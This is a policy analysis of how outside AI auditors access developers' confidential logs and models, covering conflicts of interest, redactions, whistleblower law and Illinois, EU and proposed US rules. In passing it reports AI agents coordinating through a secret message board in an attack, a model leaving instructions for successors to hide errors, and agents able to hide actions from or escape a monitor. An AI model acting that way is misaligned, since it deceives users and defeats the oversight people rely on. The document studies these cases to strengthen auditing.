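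Accenture, Faculty's parent company, is a difficult case under that rule. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained to help corporate clients use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but that part of its business would suffer if Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, so its managers have an interest in Faculty's findings. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI the same month, so it also works closely with a company that could profit from Anthropic's secrets. Faculty could separate its audit staff from Accenture's consultants and tie no one's pay to sales of Claude, but Accenture would still have an interest in the findings.

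Goodfire also has ties to both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an auditor that may receive another offer has a reason to please the potential buyer. Anthropic took part in a $50 million investment round in Goodfire in April 2025. A small shareholder normally has no right to see a company's client files, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic has seen any. Still, if Anthropic has kept its shares, one of OpenAI's main rivals owns part of an organisation with access to OpenAI's training runs. Anthropic's own criteria cover whether an evaluator owns part of the developer, but not who owns the evaluator.

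Apollo Research has its own monitoring product, Watcher, and its agreement covers OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. If Watcher improves next year, outsiders will not easily know whether Apollo's engineers got ideas from OpenAI's monitors. The simplest protection would be to keep the people who work on Watcher off the audit team.

Fees matter less than an auditor's other ties to the company. OpenAI has said that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for their pilot, but they still rely on OpenAI for computing, devices and desks, and on its goodwill for the longer assessment planned for early 2027.

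### One auditor and four developers' secrets

METR had handled records from several competitors before it embedded staff at any of them under the new agreements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, with access to the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.

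At the reporting stage, METR wrote a separate private report for each company. Each company approved which of its own secrets could be made public, and METR then combined the results. A company could have its information anonymised, or leave the project without public notice before approving anything. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

This was sensible protection against copying, because no company had to show its records to another. But readers could not find out which of the four had the weakest monitoring, although the count of missed attempts at each company would hardly help a rival build a model. The report's executive summary doesn't describe separate teams for the four companies, so although the published results were kept apart, the same people may have known what all four had told METR.

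Another risk is that auditors' AI models make mistakes. People can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so auditors use the models to do it. Mother Jones quotes the Hugging Face investigators as writing that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong.

An auditor who used Claude in the ordinary way to read OpenAI's logs would send them to servers that run a rival's model. At 20 kilobytes each, the 3,000 transcripts in the monitoring example come to 60 megabytes. An auditor limited to one megabyte of notes a day would need 60 days to take that much away, but could send it to an outside model in minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on business customers' data by default, but the owner of the logs would be relying on a competitor to keep that promise.

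Using the developer's own model keeps the logs inside the company but may make the audit unreliable. UA.News reports that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors from users. An auditor could hardly trust such a model to search for the same behaviour in its own transcripts. A third option is to run another company's open-weight model on the developer's servers. The logs would still stay inside the company, and there is no obvious reason that model would protect the one being audited. It would probably be somewhat less capable, so the auditor should plant a few known examples of misconduct in the logs and measure how many the model finds.

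Transluce may use some of its own tools at OpenAI, but its announcement doesn't specify which models will run them. An audit agreement should name the models that may read the records and the servers those models run on, just as it names the people who may read them.

### Do the terms forbid competing use?

None of the published terms described above expressly forbids an auditor to use a developer's records to build a rival product. The closest is a standard clause in older contracts that limits what confidential information may be used for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its agreements with outsiders who tested models before release. The testers had to promise not to use confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise, other than to perform Services for OpenAI".

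That wording covers competing use without naming it. CSC won against Tata on a similar phrase, so a court would probably not need an express ban to act against an auditor who helped build a competing model. The excerpts also set out when the duty ends and what the auditor could say in its defence:

- The duty lapses after two years for most information, but lasts for trade secrets as long as they remain secret.
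- Anything that a tester produces with an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information, so it can't become training data for someone else's model.
- A tester's organisation may claim that it developed something independently only if the people who did so never had access to OpenAI's information.

The last rule partly solves the problem of proof, because it is easier to check who was on the audit team than what someone remembered. If a monitoring tool sold by an auditor began to resemble OpenAI's, the auditor could defend itself under the contract by showing that the tool's designers had never been on that team.

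The purpose limit is too strict, though, for an auditor with several clients. Taken literally, it bars METR from using its knowledge of a confidential weakness in OpenAI's monitor to decide what to test at Anthropic. A competing-use ban that covered only building or improving models, monitors and training methods would avoid this problem.

The embedded auditors' contracts may already contain such a ban. In the older excerpts, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester could not have told the public what it had promised. Apollo Research and Transluce have since gained the right to describe the conditions they work under, and they could publish the exact wording of their limits on use without revealing anything a rival could copy.

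## Who decides what an auditor may publish?

Auditors at OpenAI write their own conclusions, but OpenAI can have much of the supporting evidence removed before publication. Anthropic says that returning auditors decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. None of the published terms lets a neutral outsider settle a dispute over a redaction.

### Evidence that is also a secret

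An honest auditor can reveal a trade secret by including it in a published report. Every rival can read the report the day it appears, and the secret then loses its legal protection. Limits on how auditors handle files don't prevent this, because an auditor who took no files out of the building can still describe what was in them.

A report rarely quotes enough text to train a rival's model. Short facts, such as a training setting, pose a greater risk, but they may also be the auditor's best evidence.

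Suppose the auditor in the monitoring example finds escape attempts that the monitor missed in four of 3,000 randomly drawn transcripts. From those two numbers, a reader can estimate that about 1,300 of the run's million transcripts contain a missed attempt, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 360 to 3,400. That estimate would not help a rival. An account of how the four attempts got past the monitor is harder to publish safely. Printing the monitor code that failed to detect them would let other experts check the account, but would also show a rival how the monitor works.

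*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page from ISED, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or invalidate a test. It does not list commercial secrecy, the reason OpenAI gave for removing material from the report on the Hugging Face attack.

### What OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report

OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted. It could still redact their public report, and Wijk and colleagues disclose several removals that it made to protect its intellectual property:

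- Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets.
- OpenAI withheld some figures about the size of the experiment and the agents' budgets.
- It removed part of one agent's name, which appears as "PHASEONE[big]".
- It removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents.

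The missing figures make it harder to judge how common the behaviour was. About 1,200 agents used the secret message board, but the report gives the number OpenAI launched only as "at least tens of thousands". The share that took part would be 6 per cent if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and about 1 per cent if it launched 100,000.

The missing details about training may matter more. One researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another. Readers would need to know more about that training to judge whether the attack could happen again, and a rival building teams of agents would want the same information.

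The limit of 30 passages is harder to justify as protection against distillation. Even 100 short passages would be far fewer than the 1,000 complete examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used. The limit may have protected something else, such as signs of how OpenAI trains its models to reason. Either way, readers have to trust the investigators' paraphrases.

The investigators' statement that nothing else important was missing gave readers some protection. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators describe it, they would still have had to say that something important was missing. Readers could then have discounted the conclusions without learning what OpenAI had removed.

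Readers cannot learn from such a statement what auditors choose to leave out. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted, though they stand by their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

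METR and Redwood Research accepted stricter terms when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22, 72 days after the exercise ended. The summary disclosed serious problems, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. But the auditors couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers can't tell how much worse the full report is. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the auditors had not verified this. If the patches work, security is a weaker reason to keep the details secret.

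### The autumn negotiations

In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

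Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

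Anthropic's reason for treating new auditors differently justifies a developer's right to comment much better than a right to approve. A new auditor may well misread a test result, and the developer can point out the mistake before publication. A right to approve would also let the developer block a correct result. New auditors are the easiest to pressure this way, because they have no record of publishing against a developer's wishes and may want a second contract.

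In 1995, the drug company Boots used such a right to stop a medical journal from printing a study that Boots had paid for. Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had found that cheaper versions of Boots's thyroid drug Synthroid were equivalent to it. The contract for the study required Boots's written consent to publication, and Boots called the study flawed. The study appeared in 1997.

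A developer can have similar power without the right to approve whole reports. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can block publication of the evidence for almost any finding.

### The rules in the OpenAI pilots

Auditors in the November pilots have more freedom to explain redactions than METR and Redwood Research had in the monitoring test. The table draws on Wijk and colleagues, CNA, thezvi and Transluce.

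| Audit | What OpenAI may keep out of the public report | What the auditor may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Where OpenAI removed something, in agreed words, and whether anything else important is missing |
| METR and Redwood Research's monitoring test | Sensitive information; only a broad summary is public | Nothing about particular redactions unless OpenAI agrees |
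| Apollo Research's pilot | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce's pilot | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide the most important findings. OpenAI did not intend the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack for production, so a similar rule would have kept the investigators' results on it out of their report. OpenAI has a commercial reason for the ban, since such results can show rivals what it will release next. But the attack showed that an unreleased model can still harm people outside the company. Transluce will test at least one internal-only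 model but has not said whether it may publish those results if OpenAI later releases the model.

Transluce will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them in full. It can also take disputes over redactions to that committee, as it can with disputes over access. Under the agreement, OpenAI may "request" redactions, but Transluce's announcement doesn't cover what happens if Transluce refuses and the committee takes no side.

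Apollo Research also faces a restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a monitor's alerts for a week, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule lets OpenAI correct an employee's mistake and catch a secret that someone mentioned in passing. But it can also expose the source, because Apollo Research has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only a few approved employees could have known it, OpenAI can guess who talked. Apollo could avoid this by finding independent proof, but that proof may be in records it can't read. An agreement could reduce the risk by letting the auditor submit many such points together, without names or dates.

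OpenAI's September principles would also give developers time to fix problems before auditors publish them, Constantin reported. This is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, provided there is a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes the details even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. A developer has no comparable reason to delay publication of a simple count of missed attempts.

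### What auditors have asked for

In the evaluators' public letter of September, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other signatories also ask for independent control of findings, Reuters reports. That control depends on the access and protection from retaliation they call for in the same letter, because an auditor that fears losing access may soften its findings even if it controls them.

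AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, relies on disclosure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" that includes questions about how an evaluation was done and any conflicts of interest. It says evaluators often need at least 20 business days. Several organisations have adopted the standard, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI.

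SecureBio, whose own principles expand on the AEF-1 standard, used AEF-1 to disclose how much time it had with OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. Readers of the results can therefore see that SecureBio had a fifth of the time the standard calls for.

The disclosure did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". Evaluators said no standard governs what their reports must include. AEF-1 may help a developer that offers good terms, because customers and researchers can compare its terms with a rival's. The pressure to offer good terms will stay weak until auditors routinely disclose the conditions they work under and readers look for them.

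### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the company's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report. Security staff examined the three researchers' personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with him to disappear.

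OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described publicly. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

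The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

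Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. The public evidence can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three allegedly mishandled, and their accounts favour themselves.

Employees can't be sure what they may tell an auditor. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the researchers' letter to OpenAI's board, which asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties.

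Anthropic has given its staff a rule that is easier to follow than a general policy on sensitive information. They should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which the company considers likely to leak. But the exception for architectures also covers a safety question. The three OpenAI researchers had warned about new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and an employee who followed Anthropic's rule could not tell METR about such a design.

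### What whistleblower law protects

The law gives employees and auditors some protection when they take a secret to the government, but much less when they publish it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act grants individuals immunity under federal and state trade secret law in two situations:

- They disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
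- They include it in a court filing under seal, which keeps it out of the public record.

The immunity belongs to individuals, so a METR researcher could rely on it more confidently than METR itself. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, or an auditor who is neither an official nor a lawyer. A monitor's failure might not break any law, in which case the immunity wouldn't cover reporting it either. The Act excuses people from liability under trade secret law, but its text doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, and it doesn't protect anyone who obtained the records through unlawful access.

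A company must tell employees, contractors and consultants about this immunity in any contract that governs their use of its secrets. If it doesn't, it can't recover exemplary damages or lawyers' fees under the Act from anyone it didn't tell. An audit agreement that each team member signs should therefore include the notice.

California also protects employees from retaliation. Its general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected violations to a public authority or to someone in the company with power to act. A 2025 law on frontier AI also protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. They must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These laws would not clearly protect an employee for talking to METR, and the 2025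 law does not protect outside auditors.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further, covering contractors' staff and permitting public disclosure in some cases, such as when an authority has failed to act on a report in time. But it applies only to breaches of EU law in listed fields, and even in those fields an auditor couldn't use it to publish every finding that a developer wanted to keep secret.

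### Who should settle a disputed redaction

The developer knows best which details a rival could use. An outsider might see nothing sensitive in the name "PHASEONE[big]", for example. But the developer also gains most from hiding a bad result, and Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much.

Giving the auditor the final say would remove that conflict of interest. Financial auditors already have this power when they describe the most significant matters in an audit. The international standard ISA 701 allows them, in extremely rare cases, to leave a matter out because publishing it would do more harm than good. However, an AI auditor is more likely to misjudge what a detail is worth to competitors, and publishing a secret is irreversible.

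A board committee can read everything without adding another outsider who could leak it. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns, so the committee could act on a finding that the public never sees. But its members serve the organisation whose reputation is at stake, so they are better placed to stop managers from hiding a danger than to decide what the public should know.

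Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The public report would still give the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. This is the most promising arrangement for a voluntary audit, because the reviewer only needs to read the disputed passages. The neutral person who settles disputes over access could also do this job. Few people have the necessary knowledge and no ties to an AI company.

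A regulator could also judge redactions, as the European Medicines Agency does when companies ask it to black out parts of clinical reports. Unlike a private reviewer, a regulator could penalise a developer that marked too much information as confidential. But NPR reported this autumn that no law yet requires outside evaluations of AI models, and a public agency may take longer than a release schedule allows.

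The auditor could have the final say on a report's conclusion, counts and margin of error, since these rarely help anyone copy a product. The developer could propose redactions of technical details, with a reason for each, and the independent reviewer could settle objections within a few days. If the reviewer needed longer, the auditor could publish the conclusion on time, note that a dispute remained, and withhold the disputed details until the reviewer decided.

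## What do AI laws say about auditors' access and secrecy?

Illinois will be the first US state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) entitles the auditor to read the developer's records but lets the developer set many of the conditions. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. California and New York had already passed safety and transparency laws for such developers, but neither requires a yearly audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

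EU regulators can demand access to general-purpose AI models. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create two kinds of national audit. California has passed two laws about auditors.

| Law | Does it give a right of access? | Does it limit the auditor's later use of what it saw? | Whom does it penalise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, to all materials reasonably necessary | Only through confidentiality terms that the developer may impose | The developer |
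| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, for the European Commission and experts it appoints | It requires confidentiality, and authorities must delete data they no longer need | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audits (proposed) | Yes, including staff and systems | Only through the developer's confidentiality terms | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors (proposed) | Yes, on request | Only through the developer's confidentiality terms, which must be narrow | The developer pays fines, and the assessor can lose its licence |
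| California SB 813 | No | No | The auditor can lose its state designation |
| California AB 1405 | The official digest mentions none | The official digest mentions none | The auditor can lose its registration |

The EU expressly banned competing use in its Data Act, but its AI Act contains no such ban. SB 315, SB 813 and the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act don't contain one either.

### What an Illinois auditor may see

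SB 315's audit rule covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The auditor checks whether they have done so. Because each developer writes its own framework, the audit doesn't show whether the rules in it are strict enough.

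Even so, the auditor may need sensitive records. The framework has to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. If the developer in the monitoring example promised in its framework to check every agent's actions, the auditor would need the logs that raised no alert.

The auditor has a right to see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of anything the developer published under the Act with redactions. "Materials" probably includes logs and code, but less clearly covers interviews with staff or tests of a model. The auditor must assess whether the developer has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework, which is hard to judge from documents alone, so an auditor would be wise to have the contract mention interviews.

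To protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may impose these restrictions, among others:

- limits on taking notes
- limits on copying, keeping or removing materials
- review only on the developer's premises
- confidentiality.

US courts impose similar rules on people who review source code, but a judge can overrule an owner who demands excessive restrictions. SB 315 doesn't require the restrictions to be reasonable and names nobody to settle disputes about them.

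The Act also forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest". The term must cover shares, but it is uncertain whether it covers a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic.

This rule does little to prevent copying, because an auditor can belong to a rival without having any financial interest in the company it audits. The developer chooses its auditor, so it has to check for ties to rivals itself.

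### When a restriction makes the audit impractical

SB 315 has no rule for a restriction that looks permissible but prevents the auditor from doing the work. Suppose the developer lets the auditor read 3,000 transcripts in its office but bans all notes. At five minutes each, the transcripts would take one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Nobody could reliably remember for that long which transcripts looked suspicious, so the auditor couldn't give a trustworthy count of them despite having full access.

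Two other parts of the Act could support the auditor. One requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards. In US financial audits, these standards require auditors to document their work well enough for an experienced outsider to understand what they did and found. The other exempts auditors' "work papers" and "notes" from public records requests if the state obtains them, which would make little sense if auditors could never write any. A complete ban on notes therefore probably goes too far. A developer could more easily defend a rule keeping the notes in a locked room in its building.

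Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so an auditor can't sue under it to get better conditions. A developer that fails to get the required audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developers covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Denying access isn't a separate offence, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary records doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

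The auditor has more power over what it writes. Its report has to describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so the auditor can explain that it couldn't take notes and how this weakened its conclusions. In financial audits, an auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. If an AI auditor did the same, the developer would have to publish a report that didn't confirm its compliance, which would probably worry it more than the fine. But the developer could hire a more accommodating auditor the following year.

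### Who reads the full Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

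Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether the developer has obeyed these rules. State officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An attorney general who suspected the developer of hiding a damaging finding would probably need a formal investigation or a lawsuit to read the full report.

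SB 315 does more to protect developers from rivals. If the state obtains an unredacted report or the auditor's notes, a competitor can't get them through a public records request. The report must also list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had. The names could help a developer notice when one of its former auditors joins a rival, but the developer would learn of an undisclosed conflict only after that person had seen the records.

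Employees who talk to auditors get little protection. The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list auditors among those recipients. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers over their contacts with outsiders, staff might want an explicit promise from their employer before they answer an auditor's questions.

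### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can check general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, itself or through independent experts. It gained two main powers to do so on August 2, 2026:

- Article 91 lets it request the documents that developers must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks that could spread across the EU. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

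A developer that refuses either kind of request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore threaten a much larger penalty than the Illinois attorney general can, but an expert can't use these powers unless the Commission decides to act. Neither article mentions interviews with staff. Both concern models that developers supply in the EU, so it is less certain whether the Commission could demand the logs of a model that a company uses only internally.

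The experts must be independent of every AI developer, not just the one they are evaluating. This rule guards against lenient evaluations and against rivals copying what the experts see. It could also exclude many qualified people, depending on how long the Commission considers former employees to have ties to a developer.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to keep what they learn confidential. It expressly protects trade secrets and source code, except where EU trade secret law allows disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

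Experts can still remember what they saw after deleting the records. The Act's fines for withholding information or access apply only to developers, so if an expert reused a developer's ideas, the developer would have to sue the expert under national trade secret law.

Article 92 leaves the details of evaluations, including how the Commission selects experts, to separate implementing rules. Those rules could settle where experts read source code, whether they may keep notes, and what work they may do afterwards, none of which the Act itself covers.

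Developers can also give access to auditors they choose. Those that signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, agreed to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. A developer and its evaluators would still have to agree on limits to how the evaluators could later use what they learned.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The White House Accord leaves open how outside evaluation should work, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925) would set detailed rules. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House referred it to two committees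 that day.

The bill would create two kinds of audit. One is an annual check of whether a large developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, follows its own safety framework. These audits closely resemble the Illinois ones, with the same ban on financial interests and nearly the same list of permitted restrictions, but the bill expressly gives auditors access to staff and systems as well as records.

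A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including those for models it uses only internally, and report at least every six months. Answering that broader question requires more records, and the bill gives the assessor stronger rights than an ordinary auditor:

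- The developer's restrictions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.
- The assessor has to describe any material limit on its access in its report.
- The assessor may refer a violation to the US attorney general.
- Each day on which a developer unlawfully denies access counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million.

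A ban on all notes would be hard to justify under this test. If a developer kept such a ban for 30 days and a court found it unlawful, the fines could reach $30 million.

The assessor would send its full report to the developer and to a new official in the Department of Commerce at the same time. If a government official thought a redaction in the public version was too broad, the department would have 30 days to review it and could read the original text. The department would come close to being the independent reviewer that current private agreements lack, although an assessor could not request a review.

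A developer may redact what is reasonably necessary to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The monitor in the example is such a mechanism, so a developer might use this ground to remove the whole account of how the monitor failed. The department would have to insist that the report keep the number of missed attempts.

The bill also requires both the developer and the assessor to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years. This preserves evidence in case someone later questions the findings, but it also increases the risk of theft, since an assessor with several clients could hold years of their secrets. Under the EU Act, authorities delete data they no longer need, while Illinois developers may forbid auditors from keeping any materials. Storing the assessor's evidence in a sealed archive at the developer's site might meet the bill's requirement with less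 risk, if the developer couldn't alter it.

Assessors would need to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole. These requirements would address ties to rivals that the ban on financial interests doesn't cover. The Department of Commerce would have to define independence. A strict definition could exclude Faculty because of Accenture's AI business, and perhaps Goodfire because Anthropic invested in it.

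The bill's fines apply only to developers, even though it also forbids assessors from knowingly making misrepresentations. An assessor that didn't meet its obligations would lose its licence. These obligations probably include confidentiality, because the bill lists it among the duties a subcontractor takes on from the assessor. Licensed assessors would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, but a developer could still sue them for copying under ordinary law.

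The Illinois audits may never begin if Congress passes the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits of catastrophic AI risks, and cites Illinois's SB 315 as an example of the laws it targets.

### California's two laws

California's SB 813 sets rules for AI auditors but doesn't require developers to have an audit to build or operate AI in the state, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A state agency must decide by January 1, 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". An earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission and had the state write safety standards. In August, BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the removal of both provisions but still thought it was too soon for California to have its own scheme.

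SB 813 gives auditors no right of access, so a developer can refuse to show them anything. It does give developers a mild incentive to cooperate, because a court may consider a qualifying audit in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

To qualify, an auditor must manage its conflicts of interest and be independent of the company it assesses. It may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result. When the agency sets rules for suspending auditors, it must consider conflicts of interest, conduct that casts doubt on their integrity, and lapses in cybersecurity. An auditor that let thieves take a developer's logs could therefore lose its designation. Using the logs to help a rival might count as a lack of integrity, but the law doesn't mention it.

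From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling or carrying out the audits it covers without registering with the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. They also may not take an audit if a financial, business or other tie is likely to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the responsible state agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

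Digests of earlier versions also describe rules barring auditors from disclosing confidential information in most circumstances and from working for the audited company within 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final version mentions neither rule. The 12-month rule applied only to jobs at the audited company, so it would not have stopped an auditor from joining a rival immediately after an audit.

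### What the contract has to add

A confidentiality clause may not stop an auditor from using what it learns to compete with the developer. If it builds a rival monitor in-house, it could argue that it never told anyone how the developer's monitor works. A clause that expressly limits how the auditor may use the information would rule out that defence.

In Illinois, a developer could probably insist on such a clause, since the Act's list of permitted restrictions gives only examples. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's terms for a licensed assessor would have to be narrow. A ban on using the developer's records to build models or monitors would probably be narrow enough, but a ban on assessing any other developer probably would not.

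A developer has less control when the Commission evaluates it, because the experts work for the Commission and may have no contract with the developer. Unless the implementing rules or the Commission's contracts forbid the experts from using what they learn to compete with the developer, the developer would have to rely on Article 78 and trade secret law.

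## Can technology let auditors check records without taking copies?

Technology can keep almost any record inside a developer's building, but it can't stop auditors from remembering what they read. The more ambitious methods therefore show auditors less, which protects secrets better but leaves more questions unanswered. For example, an auditor in a supervised room reads the records, while one who checks a cryptographic proof may learn only that a particular model gave a particular reply.

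### Reading rooms and managed devices

A reading room lets the auditor see everything within scope but not copy it. Courts do this for source code with locked-down computers, and OpenAI does it with its own laptops. Charnock and colleagues list further controls from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, a ban on wireless connections for outside devices, and a log of which files each visitor opened. These controls are fairly cheap, work for every kind of record, and let the auditor follow unexpected leads.

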